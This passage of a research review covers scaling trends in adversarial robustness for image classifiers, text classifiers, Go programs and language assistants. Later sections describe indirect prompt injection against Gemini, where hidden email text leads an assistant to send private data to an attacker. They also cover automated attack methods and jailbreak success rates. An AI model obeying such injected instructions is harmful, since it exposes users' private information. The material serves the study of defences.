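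Results with a different kind of network agree with the law over a similar range. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) replaced the WideResNet with a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small patches and processes them roughly as a language model processes words. They trained a smaller and a larger version for different lengths of time, measured in epochs of 50,000 pictures.

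| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Larger | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Smaller | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Larger | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The larger network takes about 3.3 times as long per training step. Using it added 0.9 points, and training longer with three times the compute added 1.2. Going from the top row to the bottom one takes about 16 times the compute and adds 3.7 points, or about 3 points for each tenfold increase. This is close to the 3.2 points that Bartoldson and colleagues' law gives for the step from $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOPs, despite the change in design.

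This rate is about twice what Debenedetti and colleagues found at similar accuracies, probably because their runs never used more than a million generated images, so much of their extra compute went into training on the same images repeatedly.

### How much depends on new images

Wu, Song and colleagues also measured the effect of new images directly. They trained the smaller transformer for 1,000 epochs each time, with the same compute, and changed only the mixture of real and generated images. With real images alone, the network saw the same 50,000 images a thousand times and reached 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With images drawn only from a pool of 50 million generated ones, it reached 73.6%. The best mixture, nine generated images for every real one, reached 73.8%. The gain of about 17 points therefore comes from the variety of the images.

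Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found a similar pattern without adversarial training. They used networks built to keep the Lipschitz constant (how fast the output can change) at 1 or below, which makes it possible to prove that a given image is safe from every attack up to a certain overall size, here 36/255. They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes over the smaller ones to keep compute constant. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of guaranteed accuracy. Longer training on the same data helped much less, with diminishing gains.

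Prach and Lampert also tested whether their networks were too small. The networks could fit the 50,000 training pictures almost perfectly, even against much larger changes than the test allowed, but still did badly on new pictures. A bigger network would therefore help little with that amount of data. Prach and Lampert expect larger models to help once the dataset is a few orders of magnitude bigger, which fits a scaling law in which model size and the number of training images should grow together.

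Their explanation for the need for data starts from an artificial problem. Each example is a list of numbers. All but the last are either +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule determines the correct label from them. The last number is tiny, and its sign always indicates the label. An ordinary classifier learns to read that sign and is always right. But an attacker can erase the tiny number, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary rule, which requires seeing nearly every combination of the other numbers. With 17 numbers per example, there are 65,536 combinations. A thousand training examples cover at most 1.5% of them, and the robust classifier can only guess on the rest. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but the data needed to find it grows exponentially with the length of the list.

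CIFAR-10 seems to have a milder version of this. Prach and Lampert ranked the 3,072 directions in which its pictures can vary by how much variation each holds, then removed the top 512. The remaining directions held only 2% of the variation, too little for a person to make out much. An ordinary network trained on them still classified 85% of new pictures correctly, while a robust one scored 9%, no better than guessing. With only the top 16 directions, which hold 72% of the variation, the ordinary network reached 43% and the robust one 31%.

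An ordinary classifier gets much of its accuracy from faint signals that a small change can erase, and a robust one has to rely on the signals that remain. That would explain why robustness takes so many more pictures than ordinary accuracy does, and why the returns fall off so steadily. Prach and Lampert estimate that a classifier that compared each new picture with the most similar training picture would need about $10^{31}$ examples before the nearest one was close enough to be useful. Trained networks do far better, but the estimate gives a sense of how slowly extra pictures fill the space of possible pictures.

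### The record since 2024

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues to 71% in 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues brought it to 73.71% in 2024. When Bunzel reviewed the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026, the best entry was MeanSparse, by Amini and colleagues, at 75.28%, and no entry was newer than 2024. MeanSparse modifies a network after training, in this case a WideResNet with the same dimensions as Bartoldson and colleagues' largest, so the last gain on the leaderboard came without a bigger model.

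*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) also keeps the trained network, replacing only the final layer of several robust classifiers. The new layer picks the class whose typical example is closest to the image's features. On Bartoldson and colleagues' network, this raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. These figures aren't comparable with the leaderboard's because Wang used a different test. The new layer switches abruptly between answers, which defeats ordinary gradient attacks, so Wang designed a test that attacks stand-in models instead. A better attack on the new layer could lower the robust accuracy.

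The record may have moved so little because each further point takes too much compute, or because fewer people are trying. The fitted laws support the first explanation. According to the three-term fit, getting from 73% to 77% with images of the quality available in 2024 takes about a hundred times more compute, and the transformer results suggest a similar increase.

But a hundred times more compute is still only $10^{23}$ FLOPs, about two and a half times the estimate for Llama 7B, and companies now use far more than that to train a single language model. None of the CIFAR-10 results above comes from a run anywhere near that size, so the stalled record is weak evidence on whether a plateau exists. It mostly shows that nobody with that much compute has chosen to use it on CIFAR-10.

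ImageNet gives a better idea of what scaling up does. The best ImageNet entry on the leaderboard, also by Amini and colleagues, has 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on generated images and reached 71.54% under AutoAttack. If they used the usual 4/255 limit, that is more than 9 points above the best entry. They credit the generated data, the model size, and training changes that stopped the loss from oscillating and the network from overfitting to the training attacks. Since 29 of the 30 leaderboard entries use no extra training data, much of the slow progress on ImageNet was probably due to people not trying it.

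A single CIFAR-10 run at $10^{23}$ FLOPs would provide strong evidence on whether the floor in the fitted law is real. If the envelope and three-term fits agree at $10^{21}$ FLOPs, as they roughly should so close to the data, then at $10^{23}$ the envelope fit predicts a robust accuracy of about 81% and the three-term fit about 77%. This four-point gap is far larger than the few tenths of a point by which repeated training runs differ.

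## Why the fitted laws level off near 90%

The three-term law for CIFAR-10 includes a loss of 0.48 that remains however large the model or dataset, which corresponds to a plateau of about 90% robust accuracy. This value best fit the training runs, but the fit does not identify the cause of the loss. It could come from attacks that turn test images into pictures of something else, from flaws in the training data, or from limits of the network design and training method. The plateau might also not exist, since the largest single run used about 10²¹ FLOPs and the plateau describes budgets of 10³⁰ and beyond.

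### What an irreducible loss can stand for

A network can classify every image correctly and still have a loss above zero. If it gave the correct class a probability of 62% on every image, attacked or not, its TRADES loss would be −ln 0.62, or 0.48, but its robust accuracy would be 100%. Salvatore and colleagues put the confidence of real robust networks at 60–70% on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, while ordinary networks are often above 95%. Bartoldson and colleagues also use label smoothing, which trains a network to give the correct class a probability below 100%.

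Some of the "irreducible" loss may come from low confidence in correct answers rather than from errors. The line that converts loss to accuracy allows for some of this, because it reaches 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34 rather than at zero, but nobody has tested it at a loss as low as 0.48.

Flaws in the training data may also help explain the limit near 90%. Better generated images raise the limit, but even perfect ones would leave a problem, because adversarial training alters every image with an attack and keeps its original label. Some altered images no longer clearly match their labels, and scale wouldn't remove these cases because more training images bring more of them. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that people could take for either a horse or a dog after the ten-step training attack, though the network is still trained to label it a horse. They call this finding preliminary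 and did not count how often it happens.

The network design also accounts for part of the floor. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter before each activation function in networks that have already been adversarially trained. The filter replaces any internal value close to its training-set average with that average. Values near the average carry little information about the image, but an attacker can push many of them slightly in a harmful direction. On Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, the filter added about 1.6 points of robust accuracy with almost no change in clean accuracy. Under the three-term law, a gain of that size would take four or five times the compute. The filter also blocks gradients wherever it acts, which could hamper some of the attacks in AutoAttack, so a better attack might reduce the gain.

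Salvatore and colleagues argue for a deeper limit in how networks represent classes. They adjusted many samples of random noise until a network classified each as, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence, then measured in how many independent ways the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 ways, whereas real photographs of one class vary in only 10 to 20. The network's "cat" region therefore extends in nearly every direction in the space of possible images, and almost any picture is a small change away from it.

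Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where these regions had fewer dimensions, but even the most robust networks' regions had far more dimensions than the real photographs. If Salvatore and colleagues are right, the 90% plateau comes from current training methods, and a method that taught networks narrower regions would follow a different law. Their comparison can't show whether narrower regions cause robustness, since adversarial training could produce both.

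### People looking at the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the remaining explanation, that attacks change what the images show. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research group classified the attacked version of each of these images, marked their confidence as low or high, and then classified the unaltered version. OpenAI's GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

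The three people got about 64% of the attacked images right on average, and GPT-4 got 44%. The average human score was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, and every person's score fell by at least 21%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. They sorted the invalid ones into two groups:

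- Deceptive images, 39% of the total, look like a different class. The network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. In some of these the attack had added features of birds, deer or dogs that were not in the original.
- Ambiguous images show no clear object. One judge said afterwards that the attack had sometimes blurred part of the object into the background.

To estimate human performance on the whole test, they assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right, and added the average number of the remaining images that people got right. They then repeated the calculation without the invalid images.

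| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Network's correct answers plus the average person's on the rest | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The same calculation with GPT-4 in place of the people gives 85.31% on all images.

Human accuracy, at 90.46%, is within a point of the plateau in the three-term law, and Bartoldson and colleagues take this as support for both figures. But most of the network's failures are on valid images, which account for 19 of the 26 percentage points it loses on the full test, while invalid images account for 7.

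### How much weight the human figure can bear

The 90.46% score overestimates how well people would do under attack. The judges did not see the 7,371 attacked images that the network classified correctly, and people would surely miss some. If they missed 2%, the score would fall by 1.5 points. The attack also searched for changes that fool the network, and some of these fooled people too. An attack that searched against a person directly would find more changes that fool people. Bartoldson and colleagues say that their figures do not show how people would perform under an attack aimed at them.

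The judges' ordinary mistakes, on the other hand, lower the estimate. If the 25% drop is in percentage points, people got about 89% of the clean versions right, so they missed roughly 300 of these 2,629 images with no attack involved. The judges had little training and each classified 5,258 images 32 pixels wide, so a more careful panel would probably have scored higher. Removing these mistakes leaves a loss of 6.6 points from the attack itself and a ceiling of about 93%. Counting the 727 invalid images as the only unavoidable errors gives nearly the same ceiling, 92.7%.

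It is harder to say how belonging to the research group affected the judges' answers, since there were only three of them. They knew the ten classes well, and the web page showed their running score after each pair of attacked and unaltered images, which may have helped them. They also knew that they were looking at attacked images, which may have led them to second-guess answers that a stranger would have given without hesitation.

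The number of invalid images also depends on which network the attacker targets. An ordinary network relies on faint signals that people can't see, so an attack on it can leave the picture looking the same. A robust network ignores many of those signals, so the attacker has to change features that people use too. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily. This probably explains why Salvatore and colleagues can write that changes that fool networks do not fool humans. Attacks on a network more robust than today's could therefore produce more invalid images, which would lower the ceiling.

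Other evidence for invalid images at 8/255 is informal. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes showing an audience two attacked images with a short list of possible classes. Most people mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the network had. This is evidence that such images exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

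The close match between 90.46% and the fitted plateau is probably luck, since errors of several points are possible in either direction. The bottleneck fit puts the plateau at 87%, and the law predicts accuracy under a PGD attack that is about a point easier than AutoAttack. Refitting the law on only valid images would be a more direct test, because the floor should mostly disappear if invalid images cause it. Bartoldson and colleagues did not do this.

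### Evidence that a perfect score is possible

If attacks can turn one class into another, some images of different classes should lie close together, but *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that in CIFAR-10 they are far apart compared with the 8/255 limit. The paper measured the distance between two images the way the limit does, as the largest difference in any single pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 1, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart. That is about 54 of the 255 steps, and an attacker can move each value by only 8. No test image is closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class.

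From this they proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, provided the classes as a whole are as far apart as the samples. The classifier measures the distance from an image to every class and picks the nearest. If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, an unaltered horse is at distance 0 from the horses and at least $2r$ from every other class. An attack smaller than $r$ changes each distance by less than $r$, so the altered image is still less than $r$ from the horses and more than $r$ from every other class, and the classifier's answer stays the same. Here $r$ is about 27/255.

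Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy are not inherently in conflict, and that current training methods fail because the models they produce don't generalize well enough to new images. They caution that they measured the separation between classes on a finite set of images, which doesn't guarantee the same separation for all possible images.

This measure of distance puts two images 54 steps apart even if only one of their 3,072 values differs by 54. Two photographs of the same horse, taken a moment apart, would probably differ by at least that much. So the gap between classes shows that no CIFAR-10 image is an altered copy of an image from another class, but it doesn't show that a picture halfway between a horse and a dog would be easy to recognise.

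The ideal classifier also judges some images differently from people. If an attack changes a picture of a horse to look like a dog, the classifier still answers "horse", because the nearest real picture is a horse. The benchmark would mark this as correct, but a person would disagree. Yang and colleagues' theorem and the human study are therefore compatible. A classifier could in principle score 100%, but only by giving answers on the invalid images that people would call wrong.

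*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows this problem on handwritten digits, where the usual limits allow much larger changes. Its attacks changed digits, within the limit, so that people read them as different digits but a robust model kept its original answer. The model agreed with people on 60% of the images from an automated attack. On images made by hand it agreed on only 12%, which is about the rate expected from guessing. Training a network to ignore every change within the limit made this kind of error more common.

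### Limits from uncertain labels

Some CIFAR-10 pictures are hard to name even before an attack. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used a dataset in which many people had labelled each test image. They score an image $x$ with official class $c$ as

$$\text{label uncertainty} = 1 - \eta_c(x) + \max_{y \neq c} \eta_y(x),$$

where $\eta_y(x)$ is the share of people who chose class $y$. The score is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label, 1 if another class is equally popular, and 2 if everyone chose the same other class. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1 and about 2% score above 0.7. The images that robust networks get wrong average between 0.17 and 0.23.

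To calculate a limit on robust accuracy, Zhang and Evans assume that a classifier gets at least 8% of clean images wrong, and that the labels of those images are about as uncertain as the labels of images that real networks get wrong. Any image within 8/255 of a wrongly classified one is open to attack. They searched for the set of errors that exposes the fewest other images and got a maximum robust accuracy of about 82%. Without the assumption about labels, the limit was 90%.

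Robust networks have since fallen below the assumed 8% error rate on clean images. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassifies 6.3% of them, and the larger vision transformer trained by Wu, Song and colleagues misclassifies 4.2%. A network with fewer clean errors has a higher limit. The search may also have missed a group of errors that exposes fewer images, in which case the true limit is higher than 82%. These points are consistent with Yang and colleagues' result, since a classifier with no clean errors would face no limit of this kind.

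Another experiment in the same paper suggests that images that were ambiguous from the start explain little of the gap. Zhang and Evans let a robust classifier decline to answer on the most uncertain 2% of the test images, and its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. Skipping 2% of the images could have raised it to at most 60.7%, so the classifier had been failing on nearly all of the skipped images, but there were too few of them to affect its accuracy much.

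Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, derive a much lower limit from the Bayes error, the error rate that even the best possible classifier has because some inputs could belong to more than one class. Requiring the same answer for every small change to an image effectively spreads each class over its surroundings, so the classes overlap more and the Bayes error rises. They estimate that no classifier can be proved robust on more than 67.49% of CIFAR-10 images. Judging by the certified results they compare it with, this limit appears to be for a change smaller than 8/255, and it falls as the allowed change grows. But networks already withstand AutoAttack on 75% of images at 8/255. AutoAttack misses some successful changes, but it would have to miss a great many for the limit to hold. The argument may well be broadly right but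 overestimate how much the classes overlap.

### From 75% to the plateau, and from the plateau to 100%

Most of the shortfall between today's 75% and the plateau comes from images that people can still recognise. Rescoring without the invalid images raises the network's score by 5.8 points and the human estimate by 6.0, so the difference between them stays at about 17 points.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, also found that robust networks fall well short of human perception. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures made with it. This is partly a result of the design, because each person's choice matches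 exactly one of the two classifiers. But the most robust of the four, with 62.3% robust accuracy, matched people no better than the least robust, with 42.2%.

The comparison is fairer for 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. Their labels matched people's labels 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures are not CIFAR-10 images with small changes, so these percentages don't apply to such images. But the gap suggests that robust networks still make some mistakes that people don't, and so have room to improve.

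Compute is the main obstacle to reaching the plateau. Under the fitted law, reaching it would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs and better image generators than those of 2024. A better model design or training method could reduce the compute needed, as *MeanSparse* did on a small scale.

Prach and Lampert constructed an artificial problem in which a perfect robust classifier exists but takes exponentially more data to find. This gives a reason to expect slow progress. CIFAR-10 is a much milder problem, but a barrier of this type would look like a plateau to anyone with a limited budget.

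They take human vision as evidence that accurate and robust classifiers are possible. This is a safe assumption for the size of change they study. But an attack that changes every value by 8/255 is about 12 times as large overall, and the human study gives reason to doubt the assumption at that size.

The 10 points between the plateau and 100% may depend on how the benchmark defines a correct answer. AutoAttack scoring keeps the original label even when the attack has changed an image so much that people would label it differently. A classifier that saw exactly as people do would lose points on every such image. An attack limit smaller than 8/255 would produce fewer of them. Bartoldson and colleagues remove these images, but their list contains only images on which their own network failed, so removing them can only raise that network's score. A fair benchmark would need people to check the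 attacked images for each new model.

### Why language classifiers show no such plateau

In Howe and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training brought the attack success rate for some language classifiers below 5%, with no plateau in the range they tested. Bartoldson and colleagues' best image network classifies 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of attacked ones correctly, which gives an attack success rate of about 21%.

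Invalid examples are probably rare in language, because gibberish at the end of an email leaves the message unchanged and a careful reader would still get the answer right. An attack on an image, by contrast, changes the pixels that show the object.

The attacks also differ in strength. Gradient steps seem to find nearly the worst change allowed by the 8/255 limit, while a token search tries only a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes. An attack success rate below 5% therefore applies only to a particular attack budget, and the worst possible suffix might succeed far more often.

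The contrast comes partly from how the researchers analysed their results. The plateau near 90% on CIFAR-10 comes from extrapolating a formula with a constant term, and no run has levelled off there. Howe and colleagues fitted no such formula to their adversarially trained classifiers. If they had, it might also have predicted a plateau.

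## Robustness against attacks that training did not include

The plateau on CIFAR-10 and the trends for spam filters both come from tests in which the attack closely resembled the one in training. The image networks faced changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value in both training and testing, and the spam filters faced gibberish at the end of a message in both. Real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to the attacks a developer trained against. Robustness to attacks that training did not include is called transfer, and researchers have to measure it separately.

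Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss low under the worst change in the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. The training objective doesn't include changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, so two networks can do equally well inside the set and very differently outside it. A fitted scaling law has the same limit. Its irreducible error of 0.48 applies to changes of up to 8/255, and all its constants could be different for another kind of change.

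An attacker can run the training attack's search for longer, use a different search, or change a part of the input that training left alone. The attacker can also build a new attack against the finished model, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

### Text classifiers

In their mildest test, Howe and colleagues only made the attack stronger. They trained classifiers against GCG, the gradient-guided search for suffixes, with up to 64 iterations per attack, and then tested them with 128. Protection carried over to the stronger attack at every model size, and within each model family all sizes improved at about the same rate.

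Models trained only against GCG also became robust to BEAST, an attack that needs no gradients. Their robustness to BEAST was proportional to their robustness to GCG, and model size neither helped nor hurt. This is a fairly easy test, since BEAST is weaker than GCG and, like GCG, puts its tokens at the end of the prompt.

Training against a weak attack and testing against a stronger one gave mixed results. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, the July 2024 version of their study, Howe, Zajac and colleagues trained Pythia models against RandomToken, which only guesses suffixes, and tested them against GCG. The attack success rate fell below 25% within four rounds of training for models with more than 100 million parameters, but was still near 70% after ten rounds for smaller models. The researchers suggested that robustness might transfer between attacks only above a certain model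 size.

The June 2025 version instead found that training against RandomToken helped small models more than larger ones. This training lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models detect attacks with simple rules, so training on many messages with strange endings helps them. Larger models start out more robust and may need to train on more sophisticated attacks to improve further.

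Some of the reversal could also come from the tests, since the 2024 version used 10 iterations of GCG and the 2025 version used 128. A large model could have learned enough to withstand the short attack but not the long one. In the 2025 version, the smallest models also got up to 250 rounds of RandomToken training, while the largest got five.

In a harder test, Howe and colleagues ran GCG against the trained models again but inserted its ten tokens 90% of the way through the message. Larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness. Smaller ones improved more slowly as training went on, or stopped improving.

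The model size needed for this robustness seems to depend on the task. On Spam, even the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, was robust to text inserted at the new position, but a model of that size was not robust on Harmless, a much harder task.

When the attack put its tokens at the start of the message, no model size was reliably robust. Howe and colleagues ran this test with only one random seed, because an attack at the start can't reuse work on earlier text and so takes much more compute.

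The larger models resisted attack text inserted 90% of the way through a message, but not attack text at the start. This suggests that they had learned more than to discount the last ten tokens, but had not learned to recognise spam whatever surrounds it. Howe and colleagues think that resisting attacks less like the training attack takes a larger model. If so, a big enough model might also resist text at the start, but no model they tested did. Text at the start may also be harder to resist for a reason unrelated to training. These models process tokens from left to right, so early tokens can affect how the model processes the whole message, while a suffix affects only the last few steps.

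### Other kinds of change to an image

Most adversarial training on ImageNet limits how far each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, may move, usually to 4/255. Researchers also test robustness under two other limits. One caps the overall size (L2 norm) of the change at 2, and some of the CIFAR-10 tests use the same kind of limit. The other caps the sum of the absolute changes at 75. A typical test image has about 150,000 values. The 4/255 limit lets an attacker shift all of them slightly, while the limit of 75 lets an attacker move 75 of them from one end of the scale to the other.

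In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained networks only against 4/255 changes and tested them with AutoAttack under all three limits. The first four rows of the table show a small network, ConvNeXt-T, trained in different ways. The last row shows a much larger network from another study.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | 4/255 per value (trained) | Overall size 2 | Sum of changes 75 |
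|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, basic training | 64.0% | 37.1% | 28.9% | 8.8% |
| The same with different first layers | 64.2% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 18.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, starting from an ordinary trained network | 69.4% | 41.6% | 42.4% | 18.9% |
| The same with heavily altered training pictures | 71.0% | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| AdvXL, one billion parameters | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The networks in the first two rows are almost equally robust to the attack used in training, but the second is about twice as robust under the limit on the sum. They differ only in their first layers. The first network uses the standard design, which cuts the picture into separate squares of 4 × 4 pixels. The second shrinks the picture more gradually, in two steps, with almost no extra parameters.

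Heavily distorting and mixing the training images raised robust accuracy on the trained attack by 4.9 points but lowered it on the other two by about 4 points each. Testing only the trained attack would have missed these losses. In networks with the replacement first layers, the same change improved robustness to all three attacks, so a change in the training method can help or harm robustness to untrained attacks depending on the network.

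The AdvXL models became more robust to attacks not used in their training as scale increased. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained these vision transformers, which have up to a billion parameters, on more than a billion web images. Like ΔCLIP, the models were trained mostly on small images with weak attacks, then briefly on larger images with stronger attacks. All the training attacks were limited to changing each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its full range.

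The largest model beat the previous best result by 11.4 points on the attack used in training. On two attacks not used in training, it beat the best earlier models trained against 4/255 changes by 14.2 and 12.9 points. Robustness to these two attacks therefore grew at least as much as robustness to the one used in training.

Model size probably explains only a small part of this gain. The next-largest AdvXL model, trained on the same images with the same schedule, scored 69.8%, 69.8% and 46.0%, according to figures Wang and colleagues published with their code. The largest model scored between 0.6 and 1.2 points higher. The rest of the gain came from the data, the training method and the step up from the much smaller networks of earlier studies, but these results don't show how much each contributed.

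The largest model is still about 24 points less accurate under the limit on the sum than under the limit used in training. Failed transfer may not explain the whole gap, because the three limits were not chosen to be equally hard. Training against several kinds of change at once would cover more attacks, but Singh and colleagues point out that such networks do worse on each kind than networks trained on that kind alone.

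### Three defences for Go programs

Robustness should be easier to achieve in Go, since an attacker can only make legal moves. The main known weakness is also simple enough that people can teach beginners to defend against it. The attacker exploits it by getting KataGo to build a group of stones that closes into a loop, and KataGo does not recognize that the group is in danger until it is too late.

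*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tests three defences and trains new opponents against each. The opponents could query the defended program's network but could not see its parameters. KataGo plays at a superhuman level even when it examines as few as 64 future positions per move.

| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-written positions | A new attack without a loop | 512 | 91% |
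| Training on hand-written positions | A variant of the loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against new opponents | The last opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds against new opponents | An opponent from outside the series | 512 | 81% |
| A vision transformer network | A variant of the loop | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of the games KataGo played against itself started from hand-written positions based on the attack, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original opponent. But the researchers then trained that opponent further against the retrained KataGo, using 8% as much compute as the defence, and the opponent's win rate rose from 0% to 92%.

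Another opponent used a different attack, which steered KataGo into giving away two stones for no benefit in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stopped KataGo from recapturing. This attack worked less well when KataGo examined more positions.

The second defence repeated adversarial training for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself, until its results against that opponent stopped improving. Then the opponent trained against the new KataGo. With enough search, each version of KataGo usually beat the opponent it had trained against and all earlier ones. But further training usually let the opponent win again, at least when KataGo searched little.

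The nine opponents all used loops, which varied in size, position and the stones inside them. People handle these variations about equally easily, but KataGo's defence against one did not carry over smoothly to the next.

The training made KataGo harder to beat. An opponent that was not used in the training won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo against them, which limited the variety of attacks KataGo could learn from.

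The third defence tested an idea from KataGo's developer. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might have learned a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that rule might fail on large loops. The researchers trained a vision transformer from scratch until it played at top human level, but it also lost to the loop attack. Even the original opponent, which human amateurs can beat, won 2.5% of games against it with no further training.

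The researchers now suspect that self-play leaves the program vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks, because a program that practises only against itself rarely meets a strategy that it would not use. The experiments did not vary network size, so they don't show how the transfer of robustness to new attacks changes with size. The researchers found that defending against any single fixed attack took little compute, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work.

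### Adversarial training for Gemini

Language assistants now read email, calendars and web pages for their users, which exposes them to prompt injection. When a user asks an assistant to summarise an email, an instruction hidden in the email may make the assistant send private information to the attacker.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained its Gemini models to resist these attacks. The researchers used three automatic methods to write the attacks' hidden text. TAP and Actor Critic write it in ordinary language, while Beam Search produces random-looking tokens. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash without special defences, a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to create.

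To train Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind generated conversations involving many tools and kinds of private information, and inserted thousands of attacks that had worked. The model was trained on responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the hidden instructions. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results measure transfer to a new tool. Here are the success rates of new attacks built against each model.

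| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from about 89% to 42%. Robustness to random-looking text carried over completely to the calendar tool, but TAP still succeeded almost every time.

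Shi and colleagues tested both models on 1,799 prompts containing attacks built against Gemini 2.0, for five tools that were not in the training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had not also built new attacks against it.

The two models also differ in general ability, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Shi and colleagues think that Gemini 2.5's greater ability probably helped the ordinary-language attacks succeed, since models that are better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack.

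In the hardest case, a warning at the end of the prompt against revealing private information was more effective than the training. In the calendar test, it reduced TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But such a warning may also stop the assistant from sharing information when the user wants it to.

Robustness also did not rise steadily with size among the seven open models in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*. Comparisons of newer and older models do not show a steady gain either. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found that attacks succeeded 8.19% of the time on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 2.72% of the time on the older Fable 5, though a different model wrote the attacks for each.

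### SecPO

In October 2026, *SecPO* reported that adversarial training against prompt injection transferred much better to attacks not included in training. Meta-SecAlign, the best earlier defence that works by training the model, was trained on a fixed set of simple attacks. It did well against attacks of that kind but very badly against attacks built to beat it. SecPO changes both the training attacks and the loss.

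For each training example, an attacker model writes injections, a judge model scores how close each one comes to succeeding, and the attacker uses the scores to write better ones. The attacker gets 240 attempts against the current version of the model being trained.

Both methods train on pairs of responses to an injected input $x_{\text{inj}}$. The good response $y_w$ follows the user, and the bad response $y_l$ follows the injection. Meta-SecAlign's loss also keeps the model close to how the undefended model behaves on the same injected input, which works against the training because the undefended model often obeys injections. SecPO compares it with how the undefended model behaves on the clean input $x_{\text{clean}}$, the same text without the injection:

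$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - m_0)\big), \qquad m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_{\text{inj}})}, \qquad m_0 = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{undef}}(y_w \mid x_{\text{clean}})}{\pi_{\text{undef}}(y_l \mid x_{\text{clean}})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$ on input $x$, and $\pi_{\text{undef}}$ is the same probability for the undefended model. The margin $m$ measures how strongly the model in training prefers the good response on the injected input, and $m_0$ measures how strongly the undefended model prefers it on the clean input. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as $m$ rises above $m_0$.

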